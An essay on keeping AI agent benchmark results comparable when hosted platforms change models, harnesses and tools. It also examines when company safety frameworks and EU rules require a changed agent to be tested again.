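Readers can notice such problems only if evaluators publish enough detail. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still couldn't decide which report to cite. One report had used the official harness and the other a custom one, and the official harness's version label had since been reassigned to different code.

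They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers, eight on agents and four on older tests in which a model answers questions or writes short programs. For each of five kinds of information, a paper got 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

| Information | Eight agent papers | Four older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and marking | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness, tools and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
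| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Causes of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

AgentBench scored highest of the agent papers, at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20. None of the eight gave a digest of the test environment, a fingerprint calculated from its contents. Several instead gave a tag, which developers can later attach to different contents.

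The harness row slightly raises the agent average, which would be 0.36 without it, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that this row, which the older benchmarks don't have, lowers the average. The gap comes mainly from the benchmark details, costs and causes of failure.

One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and the scores aren't entirely consistent. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both state how they sampled answers and how many attempts they allowed, and neither names the software that ran the open models, yet SWE-bench got 0.5 for its settings and AgentBench got 1. The text and the table also give different scores for AgentBench's benchmark details. Correcting either inconsistency would change the agent average by only about 0.01. A bigger limitation is that the scores cover the papers that introduced the benchmarks, some of which are several years old. Reports that quote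 results on those benchmarks in 2026 may disclose more or less.

The audit found omissions but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore recommend that the harness write a record automatically at the end of each run, and they supply patches of about 30 lines that do this for two open-source agents.

### Recording the configuration and the date

The list below starts from their template and adds items that matter for hosted agents, such as reasoning effort, memory settings and network access.

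| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact ID requested, any ID returned, reasoning effort, sampling settings |
| Harness | Name, version or commit, full instructions, memory settings, limits on steps, tokens and time |
| Tools and permissions | Every tool with its version, MCP servers, skills, network access, approval rules |
| Environment | Digest of the sandbox image, installed packages, files left from earlier sessions |
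| Tasks | Benchmark version, number of tasks, any tasks left out |
| Marking | Version of the marking code, any judge model, attempts per task and how they were combined |
| Date | Start and end time of each attempt |
| Results | Outcome and cost of each attempt, cause of each failure, full log |

The number of tasks used from a benchmark can affect whether scores are comparable. Kapoor and colleagues used the original airline tasks of τ-bench. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Listing both sets of scores under "τ-bench airline" would mix results from different tests.

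Readers can use the date to detect a change that no other field records. Two tests of R1 through Together AI, one before the swap and one after, could have identical records apart from the date. A reader could compare the dates with DeepSeek's release date and infer that the models probably differed.

Logs let evaluators go back later and find mistakes that scores alone can miss. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing an agent from τ-bench's official code before their analysis of the logs showed that the agent's instructions contained examples from the test itself, so they threw the results out.

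A record doesn't prevent changes to the platform, and an outside evaluator can't fill in every field for a hosted agent. The evaluator should write "unknown, controlled by the provider" in the remaining fields so that readers don't think they were overlooked.

### What developers can pin

Pinning, which means fixing the versions used in a test, can prevent some of the changes that a record would only document. An evaluator who calls a model directly can request a specific model snapshot, install exact versions of the client software and choose dated versions of tools where the provider offers them. With a managed agent, much more of the software runs on the provider's servers, outside the evaluator's direct control.

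Developers who use OpenAI's Agents API can supply their own sandbox and freeze the software in it. According to OpenAI's *Agents API*, the company itself manages sessions, orchestration, compaction and recovery. There is no field for the harness version, so developers have no documented way to hold these parts constant. The examples request the model as `gpt-6-astra`, which has no date, so an evaluator would need to check whether OpenAI treats the name as an alias.

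Anthropic's *Managed Agents* describes numbered agent versions, each containing the model, instructions, tools, MCP servers and skills. Every edit creates a new version, and a session keeps the version it started with. *Managed Agents tutorial* (Nowicki, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends support tickets to the right team. The developer changes the instructions, finds that version 2 does worse on a set of labelled tickets, and returns new sessions to version 1. The built-in toolset can also have a date in its name, as with `agent_toolset_20260401` in Anthropic's example code.

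But the loop that queries the model runs on Anthropic's servers and isn't part of the version. In internal tests on creating structured files, reported in Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, the managed harness raised the success rate by up to 10 points compared with a standard loop. That is the best case from a company selling the product, and it doesn't say how many tasks it tested. Still, if using this harness can add 10 points, changing it could plausibly add or remove several.

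On Google's platform, developers build on a dated base agent. In Google's October 2026 documentation, *Building managed agents*, this agent is `antigravity-preview-09-2026`, and developers can choose its model, instructions, tools and files. The date may identify a release of the harness, but Google doesn't promise to leave that release unchanged. In July, Google changed the previous base agent's default model without changing the agent's name. That default had been Gemini 3.5 Flash in June, according to the copy of Google's documentation in Tech Dev Notes' *Antigravity Agent* (2026). By late October, the new base agent's default was Gemini 3.8 Flash.

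Evaluators should therefore name the model in every request to a Google agent. Listing the tools is also safer, even when evaluators want the defaults, because Google could change them. Evaluators should also specify the version of any files the agent loads. Google's example loads a folder from a Git repository without specifying a commit, so anyone who can edit the repository could change the agent.

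Snowflake lets an owner commit an agent, which creates a named version that nobody can edit. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Agent versioning*, creating an agent produces both a first committed version and an editable live one, and requests that don't specify a version go to the live one until the owner commits again. An evaluator could therefore be testing a draft while a colleague edits it. The owner can also move an alias such as `production` to another version without any change to the evaluator's code, so the evaluator should request the version by number.

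A frozen version can still refer to something that changes. In July Snowflake announced a feature that lets one agent use another agent's tools by reference. When the second agent's owner updates those tools, every agent that refers to them gets the update. Snowflake doesn't say whether committed versions are exempt. A version with its model set to `auto` could also move to a new model. Snowflake's software also still routes requests and runs the tools.

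On Asteroid, a platform for automating work in web browsers, the same version of a workflow can get different results at different times. According to Asteroid's changelog, saved versions can't be changed, and since 30 September 2026 the record of each run has included the version's ID. But on 9 August Asteroid fixed a fault that had cancelled healthy long runs for "inactivity", so a workflow saved in July could have failed a long task on 8 August and completed it on 10 August. In May Asteroid had also begun adapting workflow instructions to each model.

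| Platform | What a developer can fix | What the host can still change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents API | Model name, instructions, tools, own sandbox | Harness, including orchestration and compaction |
| Anthropic managed agents | Numbered version, dated built-in tools | Agent loop |
| Google managed agents | Dated base agent, model, instructions, tools, files | Harness and hosted sandbox |
| Snowflake Cortex Agents | Committed version | Model routing and the software that runs tools |
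| Asteroid | Workflow version and its files | Browser tools, fault handling, adaptation of instructions |

As far as their documentation shows, none of these companies promises that a saved version freezes its own harness.

Pinning doesn't remove run-to-run noise either. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Where the provider allowed it, they set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words. Agents still often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another. Small rounding differences on busy servers can change which steps an agent takes.

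### Keeping an open harness as a reference

An evaluator can keep an old release of an open harness indefinitely and use it to work out what changed on a hosted platform. Suppose a hosted agent's score rises from 60% to 68% between June and September, while the same model snapshot in an unchanged open harness stays at 55%. The model, tasks and marking have probably not changed much, so the host's software is the likely cause. If the open harness's score also rises by eight points, the cause is more likely something the two setups share, such as easier marking or a different model served under the same name.

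An open harness can still favor some models over others. Kapoor and colleagues tested two harnesses on the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web, and Claude models did better in BrowserUse while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. The researchers also called OpenAI's models through an older interface, and they acknowledge that the newer one can work better for some tasks.

An unchanged harness eventually stops working properly with new models. A software library used in the leaderboard recognised OpenAI's reasoning models by their "o" names, so it couldn't set GPT-5's reasoning effort until the library's developers updated it. An evaluator who makes such an update should rerun an older model before and after it, to see whether the update itself changed the scores.

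According to its changelog, Android Bench moved to a new testing framework, Harbor, on 8 July 2026. The same day, it added Claude Fable 5 and several other models and archived some older ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changelog has no mention of a comparison between the old and new frameworks. Unless the developers reran some older models on Harbor, part of the difference between a new model's score and an archived model's score could come from the change of framework.

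### Testing competitors in the same week

Two agents tested in the same week face almost the same tasks, marking and live web. The comparison also reflects the choice customers had that week. Kapoor and colleagues cut their testing time from weeks to hours by spreading the tests over hundreds of virtual machines, so finishing within a week is realistic for many benchmarks.

Running an evaluation quickly can cause errors because providers limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time. If an agent exceeds the limit and doesn't retry, the benchmark may record a wrong answer, which could lower that agent's score for reasons unrelated to its ability. Spending limits can also stretch a test beyond a week. Anthropic's standard limit was $5,000 a month even for its highest tier of customer, and tests that cost more needed special approval.

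An update can also arrive within a week of testing. For example, an image test of GPT-6 Sol run from 22 to 26 September 2026 would have covered the model both before and after OpenAI fixed its image bug. Alternating between the agents task by task, instead of finishing one before starting the other, lets the evaluator compare their attempts from before a midweek update separately from those after it.

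Same-week testing doesn't help with a score from six months ago, unless the old agent is still available to test again.

### Anchor runs

To compare results from two dates, evaluators can use an anchor run, in which they test the same unchanged reference agent on both dates. Any change in its score is an estimate of how much the test itself has shifted.

Suppose agent A scored 62 in March and agent B scored 68 in September, while the reference agent rose from 50 to 55. The test seems to have become five points easier, perhaps because the evaluator corrected some of the marking. Then

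adjusted gap = (68 − 62) − (55 − 50) = 1

B's apparent lead of 6 points shrinks to 1, if the shift was the same for every agent.

The shift may not have been the same for every agent. Better agents are more likely to find valid solutions that the old marking rejected, so corrected marking could help them more. If the correction raised B's score by 8 points instead of 5, B would have scored 60 on the March test, behind A. Scores near 100 also have less room to rise. If the change multiplied every agent's odds of success by the same factor, instead of adding the same number of points, B's adjusted lead would be about 1.5 points. Using two or three reference agents, with at least one close to A and B in ability, would show whether the shift varies.

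The adjustment also adds noise, because it uses four scores instead of two. With 100 independently chosen tasks for each score, the standard error of the gap would rise from about 7 points to about 10. Reusing the same tasks reduces this noise a lot. If two attempts by the reference agent disagree on 12.3% of tasks, as they did in the Qwen Code experiment, the change in its score due to chance has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Running the agent ten times at each date would reduce this to about 1.1 points, enough to measure a five-point shift reasonably well.

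The method fails if the reference agent has changed too. Suppose it runs on a hosted platform that received an update in July. Its five-point rise then combines the shift in the test with its own improvement, and the evaluator sees only the total. If the reference agent itself changed by u points, the true gap between B and A is 1 + u points.

| Reference agent's own change, u | Shift in the test | True gap between B and A |
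|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | 1 |
| +3 | +2 | 4 |
| +5 | 0 | 6 |
| −2 | +7 | −1 |

In the third row, the test hasn't changed, so the evaluator is wrong to take five points from B. This is especially misleading if B runs on the same platform as the reference agent, because the adjustment then removes an improvement that B's users got. In the last row, the update made the reference agent worse, and the adjustment hides that B is behind.

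The reference agent should therefore be an open model that the evaluator runs on their own server, using downloaded weights and a fixed release of an open harness. Even an open model is an unreliable reference if someone else hosts it, because the host can replace it. An evaluator who had used R1 through Together AI would have lost the reference on the day of the swap, probably without knowing.

### Retesting after a change and stating when a score expires

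Evaluators can use a provider's changelog to decide when to retest, and often what to retest. For example, OpenAI added office software to its sandboxes in October 2026, which was a reason to repeat tests of spreadsheet work but probably not tests of short factual questions.

This method misses unlisted changes, such as the swap Together AI made without notice. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time because an agent's reliability can decline silently. A small routine test can cover these cases. How often to run it depends on the cost of testing and the rate of drift, as in the rule worked out for Zara.

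The evaluator can publish an expiry condition next to the score, for example: "62% of 500 tasks, one attempt each, 3–5 November 2026, agent version 3. Do not rely on this score after a change to the model, harness or tools, or after 30 November without a new check." For a safety claim, the condition should also cover features that any customer could turn on, even if the tested agent doesn't use them.

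An expiry condition works only if someone watches the changelog, and journalists may quote the score without mentioning the condition. Leaderboards are better placed to enforce one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that leaderboards collect a configuration record with every score and display the details disclosed in it. A leaderboard that did this could also mark a score as out of date when the configuration changes.

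### Whether anyone still uses the pinned agent

Test results for a pinned agent can become a poor guide to the version people use. Claude Code updates itself by default, so after a few weeks most users may have a different version than the one tested. They can't use a comparison of two products' old versions, however careful, to decide which product to choose today.

A pinned result isn't enough on its own, but it is useful because many companies pin their own part of an agent. Snowflake, for example, recommends that customers commit a version before using it in production. A test of that version covers the configuration those customers chose, though the host's software can still change around it. Without a pinned comparison, an evaluator who sees the current product score higher also can't tell whether the agent got better or the test got easier.

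Evaluators who can produce both a pinned score and a current score should publish them with separate labels, much as ARC Prize labels results from its two harnesses. Those who can produce only one should choose the current score for buyers and the pinned score for researchers studying how models have improved.

Rabanser and colleagues make a related criticism of fixed test environments. Companies move their databases and rename fields, and an agent that works only with the original names will fail. The researchers propose changing such details deliberately during tests. An evaluator can still keep results comparable by recording the changes and applying the same ones to every agent.

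### What retesting costs

Frequent retesting can be cheap or prohibitively expensive, depending on the benchmark. The leaderboard's 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. A full run of ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, cost $13 on average across the models, while Online-Mind2Web cost more than $450. Kapoor and colleagues didn't test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online-Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000.

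| Test | Cost of one run | Every two weeks for a year | The same with five runs each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench, average model | $13 | $338 | $1,690 |
| Online-Mind2Web, average model | $450 | $11,700 | $58,500 |
| Online-Mind2Web, Opus 4.1 (estimate) | $20,000 | $520,000 | $2.6 million |

These are 2025 prices. A model's price can fall quickly, and OpenAI had already cut o3's by 80% since its release. But newer agents often use more tokens, and each of ARC Prize's September 2026 runs of GPT-6 Astra still cost more than $17,000. The figures also exclude staff time. Before the team built its shared software, setting up a benchmark could take one person a week.

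Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their tests only once because they couldn't afford repeats, so they couldn't measure how much the results varied between runs. An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from five runs after an important update than from a single run every two weeks.

Smaller tests save money but detect only large changes. The leaderboard used a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified instead of all 500 tasks. A test of that size could reveal a broken tool or a major new ability, and the evaluator could run the full test only when something seems to have changed.

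Retesting only after relevant updates can also reduce costs. OpenAI listed changes to the Agents API on at least four dates in the API's first two months. Running a $450 test four times would have cost $1,800, but an evaluator whose tasks didn't involve the changed features would have needed fewer runs. Unless the law requires a new test, an evaluator who can't afford even that can leave the old score published with its date and configuration, and stop presenting it as a description of the current product.

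## When safety rules require a changed agent to be tested again

AI companies have rules that determine when they must retest an agent, while independent evaluators can choose when to do so. Anthropic published the first such rules in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The European Union has its own rules for general-purpose models and for AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment.

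The company frameworks are about severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They were written mainly for new models, so it's often unclear whether they cover an existing model that gets a new tool.

### Four kinds of trigger

**More training compute.** In 2024 Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in training methods. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records this rule, but the current version no longer has it. The current version gives an example of a year in which computing power and efficiency each triple, a ninefold increase overall. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes

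log 4 ÷ log 9 = 0.63 years

or about seven and a half months. A harness update uses no training compute, so it could never trigger a rule of this kind.

An increase in measured capability is the most direct trigger for retesting, but a company may have to run the test to find out whether capability has increased. It can also rely on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing from 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic bases this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

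**A changed feature or use.** Adding a tool to an agent belongs here, as does selling a general assistant as a recruiter.

**Elapsed time.** A calendar rule catches changes that nobody recognised as important, but it can catch them months late.

| Trigger | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's policy | EU code for general-purpose AI | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No fixed amount, but every frontier model for external release counts | Fourfold rule removed | Can prompt lighter tests | None |
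| Measured capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if compliance is affected |
| Feature or use | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Elapsed time | No fixed interval | Every 3–6 months | Every 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | None |

### OpenAI's clause on new features

The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A Capabilities Report gives a model's test results, and a Safeguards Report describes the protections against misuse and against the model itself causing harm.

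The framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold if no existing Safeguards Report addresses that threshold's risks. For example, a significant change in a model's deployment conditions, including "significant new features", can make an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable".

A new feature therefore isn't enough to require a new test. If OpenAI had already tested a model with code execution, the report might still apply after customers get the same tool. The framework is meant to make such advance testing the normal case. OpenAI says it tests models at their highest settings, with safety refusals largely removed and with the "best presently-available scaffolds". The Critical threshold for cybersecurity also refers to a "tool-augmented model".

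GPT-6 Astra is an unusual case because it is already at the top level for cybersecurity, Critical, which OpenAI assigned on 1 September 2026 (*Path to Astra*). A new tool therefore can't push it over a higher cybersecurity threshold. The tool could still make the Safeguards Report inapplicable, for example by letting the agent reach outside systems that were assumed to be out of reach when the report was written.

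When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI promises to publish information about its results for "major deployments", so outsiders may never learn that the group considered a smaller update and decided against testing it.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which added a browser and terminal, it published a new system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) and, as a precaution, treated the product as High capability in biology and chemistry. But ChatGPT agent also used a newly trained model, so this case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have issued a report for the tools alone.

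These rules may soon change. OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 text said OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra reached that level two weeks after the announcement, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version since.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass to move from research to internal use and then to external release. An agent that customers already use has passed the last of these reviews, so adding a tool would not move it to another stage. OpenAI also says it evaluates at each stage whether protections are sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access". This would be a good basis for reviewing new tools, because a tool can expand an agent's access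 even if the model stays the same. However, the post doesn't specify which feature updates would trigger a new review.

### Anthropic's calendar

Anthropic has replaced the text of its policy five times in 2026, most recently with version 3.4 on 8 July. Since version 3.0, the main assessment has been a Risk Report, which covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Under the policy, Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, rather than with each new model release.

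A Risk Report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic added a feature the day after that date and published its next report six months after the current one, about seven months could pass between the feature's release and the first Risk Report that had to take account of it. The three faulty changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 came and went in less than seven weeks, so all of them could have fallen between two reports.

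Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys "a model" that it determines is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. A similar rule applies when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks in two areas, high-stakes misalignment and automated research, and gives the company 30 days from that determination. Neither rule mentions tools or other features.

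If Anthropic gives code execution to a model it has already analysed, the most natural reading of the wording is that it hasn't deployed a new model and needs no separate analysis. Someone could argue that the model is significantly more capable with the tool than without it, but Anthropic decides whether it is, and the wording doesn't require it to accept that argument.

The 2024 rule suited harness updates better. Besides the compute limit, it required a new assessment after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", a phrase broad enough to include better prompts and tools. At the example rate of progress above, the six-month limit would usually have taken effect before the compute limit.

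Another clause in the current policy could apply to some harness updates. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep using it or track and report noteworthy changes. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes sandboxing and monitoring among the protections for internal use. An update that loosened the internal sandbox would fall under this clause, but one that added a tool inside the same sandbox might not.

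### What applies in the EU

The EU AI Act (2024) has separate rules for models and finished systems. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how providers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories must update a model's safety report when they have good reason to believe that their argument for why its risks are acceptable no longer holds. The code's examples include material changes in what the model can do because of further training, additional tools or more computing power per answer. They also include changes in how people use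 the model or build it into other systems.

A provider that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. This rule is the clearest one for an agent that gains a tool, because tools are an explicit example and the assessment can't wait for a scheduled report.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are stricter but don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An ordinary coding agent is not high-risk, but an agent that evaluates job applicants would be. If micro1's interviewing agent, Zara, did this in the EU, the rules would apply to it from December 2027.

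From then on, a high-risk system will need a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if it was "not foreseen or planned" in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by planning a change and including it in the original assessment.

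A separate provision states this exception explicitly for systems that continue to learn after release. An agent that its provider updates by hand probably doesn't count as such a system, since it doesn't learn between updates. But the general definition also excludes planned changes, so the provider may not need the separate provision.

The company frameworks don't list all of these legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some of them, including model reporting, and Anthropic says it uses other documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy. Either company may therefore still have to run an assessment that its voluntary framework doesn't require.

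### Three updates under the four documents

The table covers three updates that a provider might make to an existing agent without changing its model. Its last column applies only if the agent is high-risk and the rules for high-risk agents have taken effect.

| Update | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's policy | EU code | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gains code execution | Arguable: "significant new features" | Not required before the next Risk Report: the extra analysis is for "a model" | Clearly required if the change is material and the earlier assessment assumed no such tool | Arguable: was it "foreseen or planned"? |
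| Its context management improves | Arguable: "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" | Not required before the next Risk Report, for the same reason | Arguable: depends on whether the change is material | Arguable: was it "foreseen or planned"? |
| Its default reasoning effort is lowered | Not required: tests use "the highest-capability tier of system settings" | Not required: the model is not "significantly more capable" | Not required: the listed example is more computing power, not less | Arguable: lower accuracy could affect compliance |

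A test without code execution could badly underestimate what the agent can do after the first update. If the earlier tests had included code execution, the agent might not need to be tested again. Under the EU code, for example, a provider that had already assessed the model with a full sandbox could reasonably argue that nothing material had changed.

Better context management is the hardest of the three to classify. Users may never see it, so few people would call it a significant new feature. But memory features greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and an equally large effect on dangerous tasks would surely justify a new assessment. The provider would miss the effect unless it tested the agent on long tasks.

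Lowering the default effort changes what most users get, but not the most the agent can do, because anyone can still choose the higher setting. The company frameworks are based on that maximum. Anthropic made Claude Code worse for many users when it lowered the default in March 2026, but the change gave no obvious reason to reassess severe risks.

The AI Act's high-risk rules also cover declines in performance because they require a system to be accurate enough for its purpose. If a lower effort setting made a recruiting agent misjudge applicants more often, the change could affect the agent's compliance. A provider that wants to vary the effort freely would be wise to include the lower settings in its first assessment.

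### Should every release be tested?

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between required evaluations from the three months set in its first policy to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams put frequent tests ahead of more thorough ones. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company had completed one round three days late because its teams wanted more time to draw out the model's abilities. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before it answered.

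Coding agents change much faster than that. At the rate of Qwen Code's stable releases, about 40 versions would appear in six months. A full assessment can include laboratory studies and weeks of work by outside experts, so repeating it for every version would be impractical.

The opposite concern is that a company will test the model once and miss what later software lets it do. In its own framework, OpenAI treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" because harnesses and techniques keep improving. It promises to follow these developments and reassess its evaluations "as needed", but doesn't set a date or a size of improvement that would require a reassessment.

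Banks face a related problem when they build on other companies' models. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, warns in its catalogue of controls that providers can change models, prompts or default settings without notice. The catalogue entry, *Silent model version, prompt, and deployment drift*, recommends pinning versions and validating agents again "after material changes". That recommendation covers a changed harness as well as a new model, although the entry doesn't define "material".

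These positions are compatible if the results of a quick test determine when a more thorough one is needed. OpenAI's framework separates automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives" such as laboratory studies. But it requires the automated tests only for models it covers, so an update that OpenAI judges too minor to cover may get neither kind of test. The EU code also provides for lighter tests between full assessments, at points that can depend on time, computing power or what the model has access to.

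I think cost is a convincing reason not to require a full assessment of every release, but a weak reason not to require an automated test of every update that adds a tool, expands network access or changes memory. Such a test would miss some dangers, especially if its tasks gave the agent no reason to use the new ability, but it would still be better than letting the company decide from a description of the update.

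### Planning changes in advance, as medical device makers do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can let makers of medical software change their products without a new application each time. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

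A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The test methods include the standard the changed device must meet. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release a change that follows it without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of stroke in brain scans. It plans to retrain the software on images from new types of scanner, and promises to release a new version only if it detects at least 95% of strokes in a set of scans kept for testing. The company can then update the software several times under the same plan. The plan doesn't cover making the software look for tumours as well, because that is a new use.

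The same approach would suit a change to an agent's default effort, because the provider knows the possible settings in advance and can reverse the change. The provider could promise to lower the default only if a test rules out a fall of three percentage points or more in the success rate. If the two settings perform equally well, and their results differ as often as those of repeated attempts in the Qwen Code experiment, the test would need about 1,070 pairs of attempts to have an 80% chance of passing. Results would probably differ more often between two settings than between two runs of the same setting, so the test could need more pairs. A limit fixed in advance might have helped Anthropic in March 2026, when it had to weigh slightly worse test results against a shorter wait.

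A plan could also cover changes to context management, but its tests would need to include long tasks and sessions that resume after a break. The Claude Code update that kept deleting the agent's reasoning would have passed tests that used only short, uninterrupted tasks.

Code execution fits these plans much less well. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, but an agent that can write programs and install packages can do things that nobody listed. A provider could narrow the change by blocking network access and allowing only certain packages, then test the agent within those limits. Allowing network access later would be a separate change.

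Medical software also has a defined use, such as finding strokes, so testers can define a good result. A general agent may do jobs as different as writing a spreadsheet and searching for security flaws, and passing a test on one is little evidence of how well it will do the other.

Tests fixed in advance can also go out of date. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in 2024 because they might miss new risks and its most accurate tests changed so often. A plan for testing agents would therefore need an expiry date, or a rule for replacing its tests without making them easier to pass.

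The AI Act's exception for planned changes resembles the FDA's approach but requires less outside review. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so no authority has to approve the planned changes before release.

Companies that build on someone else's platform can plan only the changes they control. A recruitment company could describe its own future prompts and tools and test them before each release. But if its supplier changed the hosted harness without notice, the company could hardly claim to have planned the change. To use the exception with confidence, it would need a supplier that announces updates early enough for the company to test them, or one that lets it stay on the old version until the tests are finished.
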